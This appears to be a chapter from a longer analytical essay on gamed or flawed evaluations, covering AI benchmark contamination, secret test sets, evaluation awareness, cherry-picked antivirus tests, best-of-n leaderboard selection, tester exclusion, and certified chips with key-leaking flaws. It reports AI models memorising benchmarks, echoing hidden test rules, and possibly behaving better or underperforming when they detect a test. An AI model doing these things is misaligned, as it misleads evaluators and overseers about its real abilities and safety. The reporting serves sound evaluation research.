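One way to measure the combined effect of tuning and contamination is to give a model equivalent questions that it can't have seen:

gap = public score − score on equivalent unseen items

Suppose a model gets 84% of 200 public questions right, but only 70% of 200 new ones. The gap is 14 percentage points. Part of that could be luck, because another 200 questions would have given a slightly different score. If *p* is each score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is

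√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The standard error of the 14-point difference is √(0.84 × 0.16/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200), or about 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 22 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 50 new questions, the interval would run from about 0 to 28 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The new questions might also be harder. To allow for this, the tester can give both sets to models that have seen neither. If those models score 5 points lower on the new questions, only 9 of the 14 points need another explanation.

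In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed results for original and reworded questions from four well-known benchmarks. On one of them, HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions, because rewording had made the questions harder. Anyone who didn't correct for this would have concluded that nearly every model had memorised the answers.

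Xiao and Cheng also checked their method against models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. After the correction, the gap averaged 18.7 points for models that had trained on the test questions and was close to zero for the two that had trained only on the official practice questions. The method did not catch models that had trained on the reworded questions, but a comparison with their scores on completely new questions did.

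More recent models show large gaps too. In *MaxxBench*, researchers took 89 DeepSWE problems, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the comparison for two Chinese models:

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

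With 89 problems in each set, the formula above gives standard errors of 6 to 7 points. The true errors are probably smaller, because the altered problems closely match the originals and each model made several attempts. The main uncertainty is whether the changes made the problems harder, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no model known to be free of tuning. The gaps are therefore consistent with tuning to familiar problems but don't prove it.

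*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes and partly repeats a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro by Schaeffer and Räuker that gets closer to the cause. The test uses Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands on a computer. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they had been in its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked.

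This example is not conclusive on its own, since music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice. But Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule, and the model still followed the rule. This resembles AV-TEST's experiment with the renamed files. A model working from its instructions would have changed its behaviour when they changed.

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of these models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers, and reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It even copied the misspelling "examble" from one of them. DeepSeek's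 base model reproduced 9%.

The test then counted every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's dropped only from 78.0 to 76.5. The method is deliberately harsh, because a model might have been able to solve some of the questions without memorising them. It also misses any question that a model has seen but doesn't reproduce.

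Xiao and Cheng found a much smaller effect on rankings. The rankings of their 47 public models on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Those models were older, from the time of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and contamination seems to have helped them all by similar amounts. ERNIE changed places because it had memorised far more than its rivals.

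Stable rankings reassure a customer who wants the best model, but not a developer who has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, because that decision depends on the model's own score. Contamination would normally raise that score and make the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Tests of safeguards can err the other way and make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact requests in a public safety test, the model may score perfectly and still comply when a user words a request differently.

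Some researchers now design tests around this comparison. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows a model tests for each feature of a program it has to write, but holds back tests that combine the features as a real user would. A program that passes only the visible tests may not do what the user wanted. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) automatically generates new questions, then checks whether models can reconstruct missing parts of them. Three leading models from early 2026 could reconstruct these much less often than missing parts of questions from existing benchmarks.

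### Who keeps the secret questions

Test questions are new to a model only until they enter its training data. A tester can publish the questions and keep writing replacements, or keep them secret and reuse them.

Under its July 2026 plan for the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST keeps the test data secret from developers (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply suitable data and a task, and developers submit models for NIST to test. NIST publishes every eligible model's score with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

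The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, with 641 trials on images of quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), 10,000 on images of human genetic data, and 3,000 on video frames that may show a public emergency. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed example model, whose average error rate on the genetics test was 56%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. None of the tests covers the dangerous abilities that developers measure before release. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other data.

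The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public. If the benchmark had been secret, a correct solution that failed a bad test would have looked like any other wrong answer. The owner of a secret test can reduce this problem by publishing a few typical questions, releasing old ones when it replaces them, or letting outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, but everyone else still has to trust the owner and the experts.

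Running a test can also reveal its questions to the developer. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, much as data from antivirus tests went back to Tencent. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the tester usually can't verify this.

A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, showed why it matters who has access to a test's problems. Epoch kept most of them private to keep them out of training data. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

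Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. That score doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke the agreement, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its model do more computing for each problem, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. A developer that promises not to train on the questions could also still use them in other ways, such as testing ten versions of a model on them and releasing the best one, or adjusting its instructions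 to the model until the score rises.

The 50 reserved problems would help detect this, but only if the effect was large. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so the model's true score could easily be anywhere from 13% to 37%. No holdout set could fully repair the damage from the dispute either, because OpenAI's competitors had no comparable access and the public couldn't examine the problems to judge for itself.

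### When a model recognises the test

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Test writers often leave clues, such as a very tidy problem, an unlikely coincidence or a user who never makes a typo. A model that notices these clues might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task.

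*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary work. The researchers collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing ordinary work, such as chatting with users or writing programs. Each of the 12 models read the records and answered up to five questions about where each record came from, for example whether the person seemed to have a real need for the answer. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

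Li and colleagues summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of ordinary work, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

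The measurement depends on which examples of ordinary work are used. When Li and colleagues had six models judge each other's conversations, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least like tests. Which model had written a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. The researchers adjusted for this only partly. Their ordinary conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what most users type.

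A high score doesn't mean that a model will think about tests when nobody asks, or act differently if it does. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, and nobody has verified that.

Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs of one test for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These counts miss models that recognise a test without saying so, and they can include false alarms. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, based on 2,544 runs of biology tasks, reports that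 Kimi K3 often referred to a "grader" even when there wasn't one. Such a model may be trying to please an examiner in both tests and real work, and may not be good at telling them apart.

To find out whether recognising a test changes what a model does, researchers need to remove the recognition without changing the task, as AV-TEST did with the file names. Several groups have done this by finding patterns in a model's internal activity that go with recognising a test, then weakening or strengthening them while the model works. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which this changed how safely the models behaved. These experiments are stronger evidence than a model's remarks about being tested, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which the developers of most leading models don't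 give the public.

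## When results, samples and testers are hand-picked

A vendor can get a flattering result without changing its product if it cherry-picks, that is, selects favourable samples, results or testers and leaves out the rest. Everything in the published report may still be true. A product may have caught every file in a test and beaten seven rivals, but buyers would be less impressed if they knew that the vendor had supplied the files or that an eighth rival had withdrawn.

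Hand-picked results, samples and testers need different remedies. A laboratory can avoid hand-picked samples by collecting its own, but that doesn't help if vendors can withdraw bad scores afterwards. Neither sampling rules nor publication rules help if a vendor can stop the laboratory from getting the product.

### The malware that Cylance supplied

Cylance sold an antivirus product called Protect, which used machine learning to estimate how likely a file was to be malicious. The company urged potential customers to run their own tests of Protect against rival products, and gave them malware to use. In autumn 2016 a software engineer ran such a test on 48 files from Cylance. Only Protect flagged all 48 as malicious, but some turned out to be harmless.

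Accounts differ on how many of the files were harmless. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, which retells a 2017 story from the news site Ars Technica, first gives the number as nine, then quotes Ars Technica's finding that two of the nine did contain malware. SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* gives the number as seven. There seem to have been nine files in question, seven of them harmless.

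The seven harmless files are enough to distort the comparison. A rival that detected all 41 pieces of malware and ignored the harmless files would have scored 41 out of 48, or 85%, against Protect's 100%. Without the harmless files, both would have scored 100%. SecurityWeek describes the seven mistakes as a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, but that is their share of the whole collection. A false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a product flags, and Protect flagged all seven, so its rate in this test was 100%. Seven damaged files are weak evidence of how often it would flag a customer's ordinary documents and programs.

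Cylance said the harmless files were an accident. It had downloaded known malware from a site that antivirus companies use, then run the files through automated packing software, which compresses or disguises a program. Attackers also pack malware, because packing changes a file's cryptographic hash and a product that recognises malware only by its hash will miss the packed copy. Some of the files may already have been packed, and packing them again sometimes broke them. Cylance said it had since started checking that each altered file still ran before sharing it.

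The explanation is plausible, but such an accident wouldn't affect every product equally. Protect analysed the file itself, so it could flag a broken file that still looked like packed malware. A rival product that relied on monitoring a program's behaviour would have had nothing to detect, because the file wouldn't run. Cylance could therefore have benefited from the broken files without anyone intending it.

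Cylance also complained that ordinary tests used known malware. Like using the WildList, this favours vendors that already have fingerprints of the malware. But an anonymous tester told SecurityWeek that he found current attacks himself and believed most laboratories did the same.

Cylance's competitors were harsher. Luis Corrons, of the antivirus company Panda, said that Cylance didn't let testers compare its product with others unless they used Cylance's methods, and then gave customers a preselected set of malware. Vikram Phatak, who ran the testing company NSS Labs, was the only person SecurityWeek quoted who defended Cylance, though he thought it had carried out a sound approach poorly.

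Even if every file had worked, the customer would have learned little about which product was better. Suppose two products each catch 900 out of 1,000 pieces of malware, and each catches 50 that the other misses. If one vendor picks its 48 test files from the 50 that only its product catches, it will win 48 to 0. Each product would catch about 43 of 48 files chosen at random.

### Who can leave a test, and when

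AMTSO, the association of antivirus vendors and testers, adopted a formal test standard in May 2018. It doesn't tell a laboratory how to attack a product. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a later edition, mostly covers what laboratories and vendors must tell each other and the public:

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Before the test | The laboratory notifies vendors at least five business days ahead and gives them a plan covering its purpose, methods, scoring and source of samples |
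| During the test | Vendors that sign up as "participants" can check how the laboratory has set up their products |
| After the test | The laboratory discloses who funded the test and any material conflicts of interest, and participants can publish comments on AMTSO's website |

If whoever commissioned the test also supplied or selected the samples, the report must disclose this. That rule would cover a test like Cylance's if a laboratory ran it under the standard. Participants must also disclose any important difference between the version tested and the version customers get, and should disclose any feature that reacts to file names that testers are known to use. Under these rules, Qihoo and Tencent would have had to either disclose what they did or lie about it.

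The standard is more permissive about withdrawals. A laboratory may refuse a vendor's request to be left out of a test, unless the test plan offers an opt-out. AMTSO encourages but doesn't require laboratories to say in advance how late a vendor can withdraw and whether they will announce the withdrawal. A laboratory may show vendors their results before publication, and may offer this preview only to clients that pay for extra services. A vendor can therefore see its score and then withdraw, if the test plan allows it. AMTSO had already added wording to its test plan template in January 2018 to explain how a set of results might not appear in the final report.

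One vendor, Trend Micro, did withdraw late from a test that the laboratory MRG Effitas ran in the second quarter of 2025. AMTSO's page for the test, *MRG Effitas Q2 2025 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2025), names eight vendors near the top but lists products from every vendor except Trend Micro. In its compliance report, AMTSO (2025) explains that Trend Micro objected to "the product tested" and asked to be left out under the laboratory's opt-out policy. Trend Micro made this request after the end of the dispute phase, in which vendors can challenge the laboratory's findings. MRG Effitas agreed and revised its report.

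AMTSO still confirmed that the test complied with its standard. Its assessor had to check that the test plan explained whether and how vendors could opt out, and that the laboratory honoured their requests. Neither criterion sets a deadline, so a test can comply even if vendors withdraw after the dispute phase rather than before testing begins.

There is no public evidence that Trend Micro did badly. If MRG Effitas had tested the wrong product, publishing the score would have misled buyers. But the compliance report gives neither the score nor the details of the objection, so readers can't tell whether the laboratory corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing result. Readers who open the compliance report can at least see that Trend Micro withdrew. AMTSO lists Trend Micro among the vendors in the laboratory's previous quarterly test but not in the next one.

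An earlier opt-out deadline would prevent some of this. In AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), vendors could opt out only before the test started. A vendor that expected to do badly could still opt out, but it couldn't wait to see its score before deciding.

In 2025, three large vendors, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, skipped the evaluations run by MITRE, an American non-profit that imitates known attackers and publishes how each product responds. All three had taken part the year before, and they said they wanted to focus on product development. Their absence is only weak evidence that they expected poor results, because they left before the test and preparing for it takes up engineers' time. But buyers could not use that year's results to compare them with the vendors that remained.

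Some laboratories themselves choose which results to publish. AV-Comparatives offers a certification for blocking process injection, an attack that hides malicious code inside another program. According to AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test*, three of the seven products tested in 2024 passed, and the laboratory published reports only on those three. Readers knew that four products had failed, but not which ones. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) says that participation was broad and that very few products passed, but not how many took part. If a product isn't on the list of certified products, a buyer can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

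Keeping vendors' failures private can be justified, because those vendors get detailed feedback and some might not enter a difficult test if failure were public. AV-Comparatives also plans to offer vendors a private test in 2027, with the same attacks as in 2026, before the next public certification in 2028. This may lead to better products, though it also lets vendors practise on a test they have already seen. The laboratory could state the number of entrants with almost no effort and without embarrassing any vendor.

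### The best of ten

Hiding poor results makes the remaining ones misleading even if every test is fair, because luck affects every score. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a product in a test and publishes only the highest score. That score was probably raised by luck.

To work out how lucky, write each score as

score = μ + σZ

where μ is the true level that all the versions share, σ is the standard deviation of the luck, and Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A single version has about a 16% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above its true level. The chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

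The expected value of the best of *n* scores is μ + c*ₙ*σ, where

c*ₙ* = *n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)*ⁿ*⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the probability of a value below *z*. The best score has luck *z* when one of the *n* versions lands at *z* and the other *n* − 1 land lower, which is why Φ appears *n* − 1 times. For ten versions, the integral is 1.54, so the developer should expect to publish a score that many standard deviations too high, even though no single test was biased.

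The last column of this table applies the formula to a rating with a standard deviation of 14 points:

| Versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Expected excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 35 |

The first few extra versions make the most difference. Going from one version to ten adds 22 points, but going from ten to 100 adds only 13 more.

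Withdrawing from tests has a similar effect. If a vendor repeatedly enters the same product and withdraws whenever the product scores below its true level, the published scores will average 0.80 standard deviations too high.

Versions usually differ in quality, so the highest scorer is probably better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the versions' true scores also have a standard deviation of 14 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(14² + 14²), or about 20 points, and the best of ten should score about 30 points above the average version. Half of that lead is real, and the rest is luck that will probably disappear when someone tests the version again.

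So the developer can privately test as many versions as it likes without inflating its published score, as long as that score comes only from a new test of the chosen version. Publishing all ten scores would also work, because readers could then account for the selection.

### Private variants on LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies this argument to LMArena, the website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. The paper draws on 2 million of the site's comparisons and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reports that LMArena let a small group of developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, the family that included the specially tuned Maverick.

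The researchers had a stake in the rankings because they had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse. In their account, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the study began when they noticed that LMArena seemed to show Aya Expanse to visitors less often than commercial models. When they asked about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. Their stake is a reason to check their conclusions, but LMArena doesn't deny that private testing took place.

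Figures in LMArena's reply make it possible to estimate how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best-scoring variant. The researchers had submitted one model twice and received two different ratings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the difference was ordinary statistical noise, because the ratings were 1,069, give or take 27, and 1,054, with a similar margin. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 14 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 28 points too high. On LMArena's scale, a 28-point lead implies winning about 54% of votes against an opponent that is actually equally good.

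Probably no developer gained as much as 28 points from luck alone. The noise halves each time the number of votes quadruples. Meta's variants were also unlikely to be equally good, so some of the best variant's lead was probably real.

A developer that could choose between scores of 1,069 and 1,054 would publish 1,069. LMArena is right that the two don't differ significantly, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the less reliable each score is, the more a developer gains by choosing the best one.

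LMArena's other replies are better. The Decoder quotes its argument that it is good if testing before release helps developers satisfy millions of people. If visitors really prefer one variant and its developer releases it, users with similar tastes get a better model. LMArena also says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. But the ranking then depends partly on how many variants each company can afford to build and test. An open policy also helps only the developers who know about it, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes this one as undisclosed.

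The site, now called Arena, has published stricter conditions for unreleased models. Under rules updated in April 2026, Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until the official release. The developer must announce that the model will be publicly available within two weeks of the score, and must give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. If the developer ends access sooner, Arena removes the model from the ranking.

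These conditions make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use. They don't limit how many variants a developer may try first, so luck can still inflate a score if Arena counts the votes the developer used to choose the variant. Readers could judge this more easily if each score came with the number of private variants the developer tested.

### NSS Labs and the right to test

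A vendor can choose its testers by hiring friendly ones or by trying to keep unwelcome ones away. The best-documented attempt to exclude a tester involved the security company CrowdStrike and NSS Labs, whose chief executive had defended Cylance. NSS Labs sold reports comparing competing products and also tested individual products privately for their vendors.

In April 2016 NSS Labs agreed to test CrowdStrike's Falcon in private. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), one of its complaints was that the tests had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then decided to include Falcon in a public comparison and got a copy through a reseller. But CrowdStrike's standard licence prohibited sharing the product with third parties and "any competitive analysis".

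On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS Labs from presenting its test results at a large security conference four days later. The court refused on 13 February, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*.

*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, from the US District Court for the District of Delaware, gives the judge's reasons. The judge wasn't convinced that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private tests, and found no trade secrets in the report. If the reseller had broken its licence by sharing Falcon, blocking the report wouldn't undo that. CrowdStrike could also answer an inaccurate report in public, whereas NSS Labs could hardly stay in business if any vendor that disputed a test could block the results.

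The judge also mentioned the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a US law that voids standard contract terms restricting performance assessments. He treated the law as a sign that the public has an interest in such assessments, but didn't decide whether CrowdStrike's licence term was void.

NSS Labs published its results the next day (NSS Labs, 2017). Of the 13 vendors covered, it recommended nine and gave two, including CrowdStrike, its lowest rating, "Caution". In CRN's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report*, CrowdStrike argues that its result was invalid because the report itself described the test of Falcon as incomplete.

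In September 2018 NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises its allegations that vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's standard, and to write licences that banned comparative tests. One piece of evidence was an email in which a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that Symantec wouldn't deal with a testing company that didn't follow the standard.

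NSS Labs also objected to advance notice, arguing that a vendor could tailor its product to a test it knew was coming. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs lawsuit takes aim at CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET*, CrowdStrike replied that it supported independent testing and that AV-Comparatives, MITRE and another laboratory had tested its products.

When CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019, NSS Labs retracted its 2017 result for Falcon and apologised. It said the test had been incomplete and that it hadn't properly set up the product with its prevention features turned on. In 2017 the judge had called the data "likely true", which turned out to be wrong. The settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the wish to end two lawsuits shaped the statement, but NSS Labs had already acknowledged that the test was partly incomplete.

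The case against the other defendants continued, and in June 2019 the US Department of Justice intervened. AMTSO had argued that a law protecting standards bodies applied to it. Under that law, a court must weigh how a standards body's conduct affects competition before ruling it illegal. But the law covers only bodies that balance the interests of different groups, and AMTSO admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members.

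In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. It didn't argue that a boycott had taken place. Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, points out that vendors outnumber testers in the market too.

In August the judge dismissed the complaint but let NSS Labs file a new one. The judge noted that AMTSO's standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs was still testing without following it. The complaint contained no facts that plausibly linked ESET or AMTSO to a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. It also didn't show how much market power the vendors had. Symantec hadn't contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage, and the judge left open whether the law on standards bodies protected AMTSO.

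*NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) shows that NSS Labs filed a new complaint on 31 August but dropped the case before the judge ruled on it. When it announced this on 3 December, NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had made progress towards being fairer and more balanced. An AMTSO board member, quoted in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, called NSS Labs' actions "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". No court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

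The faulty test is a good argument for giving CrowdStrike some say in how laboratories set up its product. It doesn't justify a ban on comparative tests, because a ban stops accurate tests as well as careless ones. AMTSO's rule that participants can check their product's settings deals with the problem more directly. Under that rule, CrowdStrike could have seen that the prevention features were off and asked NSS Labs to turn them on. The laboratory has to contact the vendor, but it doesn't need permission to publish, and it can keep its malware samples secret.

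NSS Labs itself became more selective in its 2019 comparison, hiding the names of vendors with low scores, so buyers could no longer see which products to avoid. Its new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, told SearchSecurity that the company wanted to "promote, not demote". Pressure from vendors might explain the change, but nobody has shown this.

### Limits on testing AI models

AI developers can keep unwelcome testers away more easily than CrowdStrike could. NSS Labs needed only a copy of Falcon, which it got from a reseller. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers need an account, and the developer can close it.

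Terms of service are a particular obstacle to safety research. The terms OpenAI introduced in December 2024, for example, prohibited users from bypassing its protective measures. Users could still compare how well models write programs or solve mathematics problems, but testing the strength of a model's safeguards requires trying to bypass them.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act might stop a developer from using a standard contract to ban American customers from publishing their results. It is less likely to help a researcher whose account the developer closes for breaking a rule against bypassing safeguards, because that rule restricts how people use the service and doesn't directly restrict what they publish about it.

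Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers to offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Security researchers already had similar legal protection at many software companies, and OpenAI had extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety.

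A developer that chooses which researchers to protect could favour friendly ones, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let independent organisations, such as universities, help decide who gets access. Protected researchers could also publish without the developer's approval, while outside testers under contract often have to let the developer redact or delay their findings.

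## Serious flaws that passed evaluation

Evaluators can miss a serious flaw even when the vendor does nothing to influence the test. In the cases below, certified products leaked secret keys or let a stranger unlock an encrypted drive. Nobody has shown that the vendors gamed their evaluations. The evaluators either had no instruction to look for the flaw or looked and missed it.

### Checking requirements and searching for flaws

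An evaluator who checks a product against a specification knows what to test and when the work is finished. If the Security Target claims that a router rejects expired credentials, the evaluator tries an expired one. A search for unknown flaws has no such list of tests and no clear stopping point. Patel points out that Common Criteria prescribes functional tests step by step but can describe vulnerability analysis only as a process of searching for known problems, forming hypotheses about how they might affect the product, and testing those hypotheses.

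The search of public sources that US Protection Profiles require catches well-known flaws that are easy to find, provided the vendor has disclosed what the product contains. An evaluator who doesn't know that a device includes an outdated software library can't look up that library's known flaws, and the search misses any flaw published afterward.

Evaluators examine chips for bank cards and passports much more closely. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that vulnerability analysis has five grades, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, and that evaluations at the top grade are extremely time-consuming. The evaluator has to consider an attacker with expert knowledge, specialised equipment and plenty of time. But even at this grade, the evaluator's instructions can't specify a flaw that nobody has discovered.

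How deeply evaluators search therefore depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel's main example of an attack no evaluator had thought to try is the paperclip in the PIN terminal. He relies here on published work more than on his own, because vulnerability analysis was the part of evaluation furthest from his job.

### ROCA

In 2017, researchers discovered that chips from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, had been generating weak encryption keys since 2012 at the latest. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, estimates that the flaw, now called ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices. Infineon's faulty software library was in products validated under FIPS 140-2 and in products certified under Common Criteria at EAL5+.

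The keys were for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. To make an RSA key, a chip chooses two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *N*. The key is secure as long as nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Infineon's library chose only primes of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*)

Here *k* and *a* are random numbers, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen primes (more for longer keys). In a 512-bit key, *p* is 256 bits long, but *k* has only 37 bits and *a* only 62, so *p* contains 99 bits of randomness.

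This pattern makes the keys easy to recognise. *M* is a multiple of 11, so *p* leaves the same remainder as 65537*ᵃ* when divided by 11, and that remainder is always 1 or 10. The same is true of *q* and therefore of *N*, which is public. About one in five ordinary keys also leaves one of these remainders by chance, but hardly any would pass the equivalent test for every small prime in *M*. A laptop can do the full check in microseconds.

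The pattern also makes the keys easier to break. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can find a prime once about half its bits are known. Anyone who guesses *a* correctly knows more than half of *p*'s bits, but there are too many possible values of *a* to try. Nemec and colleagues replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which left just enough known bits for Coppersmith's method and far fewer values to guess.

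Breaking a 1024-bit key then takes at most three months on one processor core, and breaking a 2048-bit key takes at most 100 years. The average time is half the maximum. The work is easy to divide among cores, so 1,000 of them could break any 2048-bit key in about five weeks.

An ordinary functional test would not have revealed the flaw, because the primes were real primes and the owner could encrypt and sign with the keys as usual. Nemec and colleagues found it without seeing Infineon's code. They exported many keys from the chips, noticed that the remainders were unevenly distributed, and worked backwards to the formula. A laboratory could have done the same if someone had thought to try.

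The formula was probably meant to generate keys faster on a slow chip, and Nemec and colleagues describe the harm as inadvertent. They blame secrecy for the delay in finding the flaw. Common Criteria gives a product credit if its design is hard for attackers to obtain, which discourages vendors from publishing it for others to check. A vendor could reply that secrecy also slows down attackers, but in this case it didn't stop outsiders from finding the flaw, and it may have delayed them until millions of people had the chips. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian identity cards, 55% had vulnerable keys.

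### EUCLEAK

Infineon's library had another serious flaw, which lasted even longer. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure chips, published it in September 2024. He estimates that it had existed for more than 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at AVA_VAN 4 or 5.

The flaw affected ECDSA, a method of signing digital messages. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and combines it with its permanent private key, *d*:

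*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

The numbers *r* and *s* make up the signature, *h* is calculated from the message, and *N* is a public constant (a different *N* from the one in RSA). Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

To calculate *k*⁻¹, the chip used the extended Euclidean algorithm. Some of its steps took slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers involved, and the differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic radiation. Infineon had disguised *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, but the random number was short enough for Roche to try every possibility.

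Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. An attacker has to get hold of the device for a few minutes, open its case, and then run about a day of computing, with equipment that costs about €10,000. If the account also has a password, the attacker has to steal that too. Roche therefore advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because the devices still protect them against fake login pages, which are a much more common danger.

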